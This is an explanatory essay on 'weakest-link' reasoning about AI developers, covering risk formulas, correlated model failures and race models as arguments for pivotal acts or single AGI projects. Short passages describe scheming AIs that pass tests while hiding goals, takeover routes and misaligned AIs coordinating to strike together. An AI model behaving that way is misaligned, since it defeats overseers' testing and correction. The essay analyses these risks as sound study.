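# The least careful AI developer as an argument for pivotal acts and single AGI projects

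## The argument and the plans built on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some researchers think a badly built AGI could cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. People who fear this often also worry that one less careful developer could cause the catastrophe even if most developers take great care. They conclude that the least careful developer able to build dangerous AI sets the risk for everyone, an inference called weakest-link reasoning.

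Large political conclusions hang on that inference. Depending on whom one reads, the first careful developer must stop all the others, or one nation or international body must build AGI alone, or the careful must stay so far ahead that the careless never matter. Authors rarely write out the whole chain of reasoning. In full it has six steps:

1. Badly built AGI could cause a global catastrophe.
2. The ability to build AGI spreads to more developers over time.
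3. Those developers differ in how much care they take.
4. One failure, anywhere, is enough.
5. Persuasion and ordinary regulation will not reach every developer in time.
6. So someone must prevent the others from building it.

The first five are premises and the sixth is the conclusion. According to step 4, there is no limit on the harm an AGI accident can do, and on this view that separates AGI from other dangerous industries. Airlines also differ in care, and some fly with poor maintenance and tired crews. But a crash kills only the people on one aeroplane and perhaps some on the ground, so nobody concludes that a single airline should carry all the world's passengers.

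### The hidden fault

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen by accident, because developers train modern systems largely by rewarding good results over many trials instead of writing goals in by hand. A system can therefore learn a goal that earned reward in training but leads to different results in the outside world. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes misalignment as a mismatch between what people truly intend and what the AI understands and does. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets two goals for a solution, which are to avoid losing control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) and to still get its main benefits. Never switching an AI on would meet only the first goal, which helps explain why people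 who fear the technology keep building it.

*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes ways a faulty program could endanger people other than its owner, including hacking software across the world, manipulating people, making money very fast and designing weapons able to overpower human armies. Karnofsky adds that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because he thinks AIs with roughly human abilities would already be a problem.

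Scheming is when an AI hides misaligned goals from its developers until it can act on them. While the developers can still retrain it or shut it down, misbehaving openly would end its chance to pursue those goals, and behaving well keeps it running. It therefore passes its tests and acts on its goals only once nobody can stop it, so the test results are worthless as evidence of what it will do at that point.

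This makes a careless developer hard for outsiders to identify. Suppose two companies release assistants with identical test scores. One model is sound, but the other has learned to do well when it is being tested, and its engineers saw an odd result and released it anyway. Customers, regulators and rivals see two equally polite products. To tell the companies apart, they would need private records of things like which experiments each company skipped and how it responded to warning signs.

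The careless company may not know that it is careless. Yudkowsky (2006) built his account of AI catastrophe on this point. Few people would press a button that they knew would destroy the world, he wrote, so the danger is someone who is confident that the button does something else. He pictured researchers who accumulate working algorithms without understanding how the combined system works, yet believe it will be friendly. In his view, ignorance is survivable if the researchers know that they are ignorant. Policymakers therefore have no reliable way to target only the careless developers, which is one reason the conclusion in step 6 covers all other developers, including some who may be doing good work.

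### More developers, and one failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI risk organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his case for step 2 on hardware. In 2006 he argued that the more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand about intelligence to produce it. His extreme example was natural selection, which produced human minds through an enormous amount of trial and error, without understanding anything. More computing power gives no obvious help in making an AI friendly, though, so cheaper computers widen the gap between what people can build and what they can build safely. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point every eighteen months. He also thought governments could not guard computing hardware as they guard plutonium and enriched uranium, since even phones and dishwashers contain computers. He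 was writing years before the leading systems needed data centres of their own. AI can now also spread through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

In Bengio's simplest scenario for step 4, if someone discovers a recipe for a rogue AI and it becomes generally accessible, one or a few genocidal humans are enough to build one. He also includes developers who build a rogue AI unwittingly, through misalignment, under competitive pressure to make more powerful and more autonomous systems. Weakest-link reasoning mostly concerns this second group.

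Others in the field talk as if step 4 were false without saying why. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay from the newsletter *The Real AI*, complains about papers that treat it as good news when AIs lie, cheat or steal only about 1 per cent of the time. Such papers seem to assume that a few rogue AIs are tolerable, an assumption the essay's writer has never seen anyone defend satisfactorily.

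Steps 2 to 5 can also lead people to a different conclusion from step 6. In an early blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky discusses a reply he expected from other AGI researchers, that if you delay to work on safety, projects that care nothing for safety will build AGI first. This reply starts from the same premises as the case for stopping careless rivals, but it treats those rivals as a reason to hurry, which is close to the opposite of caution. Yudkowsky suspected that to people who replied this way, losing a race was real in a way that killing everyone was not.

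### Three families of plan

Three families of plan start from step 6, and they differ in what they do about the weak link.

A *pivotal act* is one large action, taken by a single actor using advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building AI that destroys the world. By performing one, the first careful developer would leave the careless developer unable to proceed.

Under a *single project*, only one organisation, national or international, may build the most capable AI, so the careless developer either joins it or stops trying to build such AI.

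Under a *dominance strategy*, the careless developer still exists, but a careful company or country stays far enough ahead of it to take time for safety, set terms for its rivals, or stop them.

The three plans can overlap, since a national project might be the means to a lead, and the lead might be the means to a pivotal act. All three also need an actor who is careful, or who becomes careful once the pressure is gone, and steps 1 to 5 do not establish that there is one.

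### Where the idea comes from

The argument is older than most of the companies it now concerns. Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006 as a chapter for a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He complained that AI researchers at the time did not even recognize safety as an unsolved problem.

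Late in the chapter, Yudkowsky sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. Unanimous strategies need everyone, so one defector or a small group can ruin them. He called these unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies need most members of some large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries in the United Nations. He thought these sometimes succeed, given decades and some luck. Local strategies need only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular task done. He thought these were generally the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than pushing through a global political change.

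In his account, which of these could work for AI depends on what one bad AI can do and what good AIs can do about it. He described four combinations of the two.

| What an unfriendly AI can do | What friendly AIs can do | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself | A majority of friendly AIs can protect against a minority of unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
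| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself | Even one, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones | Local, and easy |
| The first AI past some key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold can keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | Local, and very hard |
| A single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones | None can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, and so hopeless |

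Yudkowsky bet on the third row because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence. These would create what he called a first-mover effect, where the outcome for humanity depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses the threshold. Even a tiny lead could be enough. In one of his examples, one AI invents nanotechnology six hours before another and uses the head start to shut down its rival's work. He concluded that someone had to get friendly AI right at the first attempt, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. If the jumps didn't happen, he thought people could fall back on making most AIs friendly. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, a pivotal act has much the same role.

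He illustrated the fourth row with a pack of cards, from which anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. He also made clear how much the argument depends on step 4. A majoritarian strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. He held that whether a defector can do so is a fact about possible AI designs, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light.

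*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extends the argument to any technology. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard sees the danger first but cannot contain it. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. Even if a government bans physics, the secret leaks through bored graduate students, spies and careless employees, scientists abroad discover it for themselves, and people eventually start destroying cities.

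Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries see vital security interests at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

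The first two features are a general form of step 5, and the third resembles step 3. However, the people who use the easy bombs intend to cause destruction, while the careless AI developer expects to succeed. Bostrom also noted that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to cause while the world still counts as vulnerable. This matters for AGI because even a technology that only a handful of organisations can build might then qualify. His general remedy was to greatly increase preventive policing and global governance, and he knew that he was supplying an argument for mass surveillance and for a world with one dominant power. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

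In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) applied the worry about the least careful developer to AI safety research. A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They found that most published work was local, and a laboratory that aligns its own system does not thereby make other laboratories' systems safe. A local solution becomes global only if there is some means of transferring it, such as an international agreement, or if the first AI built on it becomes the sole global power.

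Turchin and colleagues sorted global solutions by how many advanced AIs end up existing. With no AI, a ban or some other obstacle keeps everyone from building it. Turchin and colleagues identified the world's roughly 200 chip factories as a possible choke point, and judged that only a powerful global government could make a legal ban work. With one AI, the first superintelligent system prevents all others. With many, a network of AIs polices any rogue AI. In a last group of proposals, humans merge with the machines.

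All three families of plan have forerunners in the one-AI group. That group includes a first AI that seizes power and blocks its successors, an international laboratory modelled on CERN, and a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A programme that was years ahead would have a "safety time gap", extra time to work on safety before anyone caught up. Proponents thought the first concerted effort might well be the most careful, and cited nuclear history in support. Scientists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Later, the Soviets exploded a bomb over their own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives for their country's first device while assembling it. These are anecdotes from three programmes, but they illustrate step 3 in practice.

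The same authors saw a serious danger in one-AI plans. If an American AI had to prevent the creation of a Chinese one, doing so could be an act of war, and a country that saw such a system coming might strike first, even with nuclear weapons. They called the approach intrinsically risky and urged people to look for better alternatives.

### Where the steps meet their tests

Most people in this dispute accept step 1, and the later sections assume it. *How risk adds up across developers* covers steps 2 and 4 together, because the effect of each extra developer depends on whether developers' failures are independent. Step 3 suggests that care is a fixed trait of each developer. *How competition lowers every developer's safety* considers whether rivalry also erodes that care, in which case the careful developers also contribute to the risk.

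The other challenge to step 4 is containment, in which others detect and limit one developer's AI failure before it becomes a global catastrophe. *Whether careful developers can contain a careless one* covers this challenge. The plans in step 6 are treated separately, with a section each on pivotal acts, national projects and races for a lead. *One international project or agreed limits on every developer* covers the shared alternatives and step 5. *Risks that a single project creates* then covers the harm step 6 might do, especially through power concentration, the gathering of political, military or economic power in very few hands.

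## How risk adds up across developers

"Weakest link" has a precise meaning in the economics of public goods, which are things like flood protection that benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing towards them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. In his classic example, retold in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, the inhabitants of an island build dykes against flooding. This is a weakest-link case because the sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so that dyke sets the protection for everyone and extra height elsewhere is wasted. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of asteroid defence, where a single successful deflection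 saves the whole planet.

If the members contribute x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the community gets one of three amounts:

- Total effort: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: the smallest of the x's
- Best shot: the largest of the x's

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the three cases to the reliability of computer systems. A total-effort system's reliability depends on whoever finds effort most worthwhile, so it tends to rise as the group grows and becomes more likely to include someone who finds effort very worthwhile. A weakest-link system's reliability depends on whoever finds effort least worthwhile, so it falls as the group grows. Steps 2 and 3 of weakest-link reasoning lead to the same prediction about AI developers.

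Weakest-link problems give people an incentive to do their part, because a person who neglects the lowest dyke floods along with everyone else and cannot rely on a neighbour's higher one. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to leave the work to others least often in weakest-link cases and most often in best-shot cases. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. But the incentive works only on people who know that their dyke is low, and Yudkowsky's careless developer believes that its AI is safe.

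### Which kind of problem is AI safety?

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorted global problems along these lines and added further categories. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his scheme. In it, disease eradication is a weakest-link problem, and climate change mitigation depends on the total effort of all countries. Nuclear non-proliferation falls under mutual restraint, where countries supply the good by not doing something.

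A single crisis can involve several of these. The economist Todd Sandler (2020) divided the response to COVID-19 into activities such as vaccine development, quarantine and disease surveillance. He argued that countries are more likely to succeed at best-shot activities than at weakest-link ones.

AI safety divides in a similar way. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as a single best effort, and governments' refraining from seizing the benefits for themselves as mutual restraint. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats research breakthroughs as best-shot goods. It treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development in any country could endanger all the others.

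But developers also have to use the breakthroughs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. Those incidents were far smaller than a global catastrophe, but they suggest that some developers already fall well short of the best available practice.

### The formulas

Suppose n developers can build dangerous AI. Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i would cause a global catastrophe over some period if nobody else had caused one first. This probability already accounts for containment by others.

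Developers fail independently if one developer's failure has no bearing on whether another fails. In that case, the chance that they all avoid catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it. The total risk R is the remainder:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Mathematicians shorten this to 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π means "multiply these together for every developer".

If the failures are not independent, R depends on how much they overlap, but it always stays within two limits:

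largest pᵢ ≤ R ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

R cannot be lower than the largest pᵢ, because the worst developer alone creates that much risk. It cannot be higher than the sum, because adding the probabilities counts every future in which two developers would fail twice. (If the sum exceeds 100 per cent, the upper limit is 100 per cent.)

The claim that the least careful developer sets the risk is exactly true only at the lower limit, where the other developers fail only when the least careful one does too. Hirshleifer's island meets this condition because every dyke faces the same sea level, so any flood high enough to cross a tall dyke also crosses the lowest. But if the dykes can also collapse, one from burrowing animals and another from bad clay, every dyke adds to the danger because a tall one can let the sea in while the lowest holds.

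Suppose five developers have risks of 2, 2, 5, 5 and 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table gives the total risk under three assumptions about how failures overlap, before and after some possible improvements.

| Change | Others fail only when the worst does | Independent failures | No two would ever fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30.7% | 34% |
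| Both 2% developers become perfectly safe | 20% | 27.8% | 30% |
| The worst developer halves its risk | 10% | 22.0% | 24% |
| The worst developer stops | 5% | 13.3% | 14% |

In all three columns, the worst developer is the best one to improve. But if failures are independent, the other four add 10.7 percentage points to the worst developer's 20. Stopping the worst developer would leave a 13.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is still very high.

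The second row shows the limits of local solutions, Turchin and colleagues' term for work that makes one AI safe. In the example, total risk falls by less than three points even though two developers become perfectly safe, which no one expects of a real company.

The worst developer matters so much mainly because it has so much risk to remove. If failures are independent, cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about 0.87 of a point, while the same cut at a developer with a 2 per cent risk lowers the total by about 0.71. That difference is modest, but the safer developer has only two points to remove, and they may be much harder to remove than the first few points at a careless company.

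Independent failures therefore behave more like Hirshleifer's total-effort case than his weakest-link case. If each developer's contribution to the danger is −ln(1 − pᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm, the contributions add up exactly. This differs from people building a wall together, where a strong builder can make up for a lazy one, because a developer's contribution can't fall below zero. Even a perfectly safe developer can offset someone else's carelessness only by changing what the other developer does or by helping to contain the result.

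### Many careful developers

If the five developers were replaced with twenty that were all as careful as the best of them, each would carry a 2 per cent risk. Assuming they fail independently, the total risk would be 33.2 per cent, slightly more than before. Because all twenty are equally careful, there would be no least careful developer for a policy to find and stop.

Such a group could go wrong through honest mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action that affects all the others. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges for themselves whether to act. Someone will then act more often than is best, because only one person has to misjudge the action as a good idea. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a copy of a powerful new model and have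 to decide whether it is safe to release. If the model is dangerous, one laboratory can cause the harm by releasing it, even if the other nineteen correctly decide not to.

This problem has milder remedies than stopping anyone. The online encyclopedia entry *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that people could decide as a group, talk to the others before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to the others' views. If any laboratory's serious doubt were enough to delay a release, having more laboratories would reduce the risk, because there would be more chances to notice a fault. But rivals would have to show each other their evidence and accept delays that might cost them money.

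### When developers fail together

The independent figures all assume that different developers make unrelated mistakes. Software engineers once hoped for similar independence in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and the computer goes with the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that most versions are wrong at once shrinks very fast as versions are added.

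*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had misread the same parts of the problem.

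Programs written by AI systems also tend to share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents, which used 23 models between them, and found many shared failures. It also reports that Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs' mistakes had been independent.

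Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even those built by different companies on different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warned that many models could fail at once.

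Models from different companies therefore don't reliably fail in different ways. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failure. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the similarity of each pair of models by how well their answers compressed together as computer files, since texts with common patterns compress better together. They then gave the models ten separate sets of test questions. On a scale where zero means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so even the latter failed together more than chance would predict. When they compared the meaning of the answers instead, the most and least similar pairs differed very little in shared failure.

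Some of the evidence that different developers' models make the same errors is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which can itself make their errors correlate. Two models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot.

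*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the broader objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. Many models get the hard questions wrong, so some shared failure reflects only the difficulty of the questions. This matters for measuring how alike the models are, but less for the total risk, because if alignment is very hard, developers with quite different methods could still fail together.

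None of these experiments tested catastrophes, and different developers' models could give the same wrong answers about chemistry without sharing the fault that makes an AI seek power. But AI companies use similar training methods, and a hidden flaw in a shared method could plausibly make several of them fail at once. Copying makes this more plausible, because if ten companies build on the same open-weight model, they may all inherit its flaws.

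If each developer's risk stays the same but part of it has a shared cause, it is less likely that at least one developer fails and more likely that they all do. In the example of twenty developers at 2 per cent each, half of each developer's risk might come from a training method they all use. The method has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would make all twenty fail, and the rest of each developer's risk is independent. The chance of at least one failure then falls from 33.2 per cent to 19.2 per cent, because many of the failures now happen together. But the chance that all twenty fail rises from practically zero to 1 per cent, and in that case no developer has a sound AI to help with containment.

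*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an online debate about a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, considers an extreme case. Hubinger expects the training that produces a generally capable AI to be much the same everywhere, so either nearly all advanced AIs will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. He thinks organisations will copy each other's methods even after those methods have shown safety problems. If the resulting AIs were scheming and had the same goals, they could wait for the best moment and act together.

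A critic replied that alignment also depends on the later training that adapts an AI to particular tasks, and that this training varies a great deal. The critic added that later systems should turn out differently if people can learn from the faults of early ones. Hubinger answered that the later training mostly points an already general system at a task and does not change whether the system is aligned.

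If Hubinger is right, weakest-link reasoning loses much of its force. Developers would have nearly the same risk and fail in nearly the same cases, so stopping even most of them would barely change the total risk, which would depend almost entirely on whether their common method works.

The exact weakest-link case requires a different kind of overlap. This could arise fairly naturally if every developer trained similar models with the same method, and the careful ones added extra tests and delayed release if a test failed. Extra tests can only remove failures, so the careful developers would fail only in cases where the careless ones fail too. This no longer holds once a careful developer builds something different. If it has the most capable model, for example, it may meet dangers that a careless company two years behind could not yet have created.

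### What lowers the total

People can change four things that affect the total risk. The number of developers and the risk each one runs, pᵢ, appear directly in the formula. The other two affect pᵢ, which depends on the length of the period it covers and, in part, on whether others contain a failure.

The most direct way to lower the total risk is to have fewer developers. Cutting the twenty independent developers to ten would lower it from 33.2 to 18.3 per cent, if the remaining ten stayed as careful as before. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on the subject, suggests slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities and notes that mergers or joint research projects could also reduce the number of independent actors.

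Another is a higher minimum standard of care for every developer. Suppose a standard reduces the risk posed by the worst of the original five developers from 20 to 5 per cent and leaves the others unchanged. The total risk falls from 30.7 to 17.7 per cent. That is three-quarters of the reduction from stopping the worst developer, but no developer has to stop. If careless developers mainly neglect existing methods, as the *Singapore Consensus* suggests for recent incidents, such a standard might not require new discoveries.

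Varian's analysis favours a minimum standard for a different reason. He found that making people pay for the failures they cause does not in general produce the best level of effort in a weakest-link system. It works better for a court to set a standard of due care and hold only those who fall below it liable. For AI, regulators would have to enforce the standard in advance, since there might be no court left to award damages after a global catastrophe.

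The developers could also spend less time exposed to the danger. If 30.7 per cent is the five developers' risk for one year and nothing changes, their risk is 51.9 per cent over two years and 16.7 per cent over six months. These figures assume that the risk in each year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. If the real danger is a hidden flaw that either exists or does not, getting through the first year safely is some evidence that the second will be safe too. AI Safety Fundamentals describes the dangerous period as the time between when someone can build powerful AI and when someone can build it safely. Safety research could shorten this period, and so could slower progress in building powerful AI while safety research continued.

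The last way to reduce the risk is to contain failures once they happen. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how institutions would respond together when prevention fails.

AI Safety Fundamentals lists several other measures that would change how developers behave. Governments could penalise risky deployment, developers could prove to each other that they are not cutting corners, and people about to deploy AI could get better information about the dangers. AI companies could also commit to sharing the benefits, so that losing a race would be less bad for them. All of these lower some of the pᵢ, and none requires a careful developer to take control of the others.

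### One project in place of many

A single project reduces the number of developers to one. Its effect on the formula is to replace the whole product with a single number, q, which is the new project's own risk of causing a catastrophe. If nobody builds dangerous AI outside it, the project lowers the total risk only if

q < R

In the five-developer example, a single project is safer if its probability of failure, q, is below 30.7 per cent when the developers' failures are independent, or below 20 per cent when the other four would have failed only if the worst one did. A supporter of a single project has to show only that its risk would be lower than the existing developers' combined risk, not that it would be very safe.

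That test is easier to pass than it first appears, but q could be lower than the 2 per cent of the most careful developer in the group or higher than 20 per cent, because the project would be a new organisation. It might take its managers from the careful company and most of its engineers from the careless one, or answer to a government that wants results before an election. It might also use its members' combined computing power to build a much more capable, and possibly more dangerous, system than any of them could have built alone. But the project would have no rival close behind and could put every available safety researcher on the same problem, which could reduce its risk.

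Comparing q with the old total also favours the project. If a minimum standard could reduce the total to 17.7 per cent, a project with a risk of 25 per cent would be safer than doing nothing but riskier than the standard. The right comparison is between q and the risk under the best alternative that people could actually bring about. And q counts only catastrophes caused by AI accidents, not the risk that whoever controls the project uses it to seize power.

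A single project reduces the total risk much less if it leaves a developer out. Suppose the four more careful developers merge and the worst one, perhaps in another country, carries on. If the merged project has a risk of 5 per cent, the total is 24 per cent. Even if the merged project were perfectly safe, the outside developer's 20 per cent risk would remain. On these numbers, the merger makes sense only if it also gives the careful developers some way to influence, stop or contain the one outside.

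A single project also exposes every user to the same faults, as a common training method does for those twenty developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that wide reliance on a small number of models already creates single points of failure, because a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. With a single project, outsiders would have no competitor's model, trained in a different way, to check the project's answers against. The project could maintain such a model itself by giving a separate team different data and methods and asking it to look for faults in the main system, but it would then be funding the kind of rival it was created to avoid.

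## How competition lowers every developer's safety

The formulas for total risk treat each developer's care as fixed, but competition can reduce it. A company that would test a model for six months without rivals may test it for two if a competitor is about to release something similar. A careless developer then adds more than its own risk to the total, because it also makes careful developers more dangerous.

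Researchers usually study this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone, and three models of AI races have such equilibria, for different reasons.

### A race in which only the winner builds AGI

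*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the three, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers never finish, so their safety levels don't directly affect the outcome.

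A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. Teams do not mind who wins when e = 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the last case was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

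If the teams know everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead, Δ, which is its capability minus the runner-up's. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To catch up, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning that way is also s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two options are equally good when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

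If the leader were any safer than Δ/e, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety and overtaking it. The leader can be completely safe only if its lead, Δ, is at least e.

If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead would cut that to 20 per cent. The runner-up in this example builds nothing, but the leader would have chosen total safety if it had no competitor.

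The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities teams might have, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams competing alone, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. But risk can fall with more teams when each knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, it falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the winner of a larger field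 is rarely weak.

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. If a team knows it is weak, cutting safety may be its only chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to respond. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that secrecy can sometimes make a race safer, but noted that it also makes trust harder to build.

These results depend heavily on how much precautions slow a team down. If μ is large, skill matters far more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions, and the race is fairly safe. If μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. As a rough guide to the real slowdown, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Other precautions may slow a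 team much less, and some may even save time by catching faults early.

### A contest in which everyone matches the most reckless

The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, allows more than one team to finish. Two or more developers each build an AI and choose how loosely to restrict it. A less restricted AI is more powerful, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it triggers a catastrophe for everyone. That level is the same for all developers, so the risk depends only on the least restricted AI. This is Hirshleifer's island again, except that people with lower dykes now also have a better chance of winning a prize.

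If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for the prize. When developer i chooses looseness xᵢ, its chance of winning is

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + xₙ^α)

where α measures how decisive a stronger AI is. If one of two developers is 10 per cent looser than the other, it wins 57 per cent of the time when α is 3, but 95 per cent of the time when α is 30. A catastrophe costs each developer 1. Winning is worth v, which can differ between developers, and losing the contest is worth 0.

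If one developer restricts its AI more tightly than the loosest developer does, it can loosen its restrictions to the same level without adding risk, because the loosest developer already determines the risk. Loosening them also improves its chance of winning, so it does. In any equilibrium where developers do not choose at random, they all end up with equally loose restrictions, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others.

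How loose the restrictions are depends only on the developer with the highest v. That developer has the most to gain from loosening them further, so a level of restriction can last only if that developer is content with it.

Polborn illustrates a v of zero with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Compton later went ahead, when calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly below three in a million. A developer with a v of zero gains nothing by loosening its restrictions, but keeping them tight would not make the world safer either, because the danger comes from the developer with the loosest restrictions.

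Even a small prize can lead to large risks. Suppose that risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen, and that two developers each value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 per cent if α is 3 and 42 per cent if α is 30. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody restricts anything, because a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would hurt its own chances of winning without protecting anyone.

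Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes the contest safer, which is the opposite of the usual result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When α is 3, five developers who all value winning equally run a risk of just under 5 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for two. With more rivals, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to win the contest, while dying in a catastrophe is just as bad as before.

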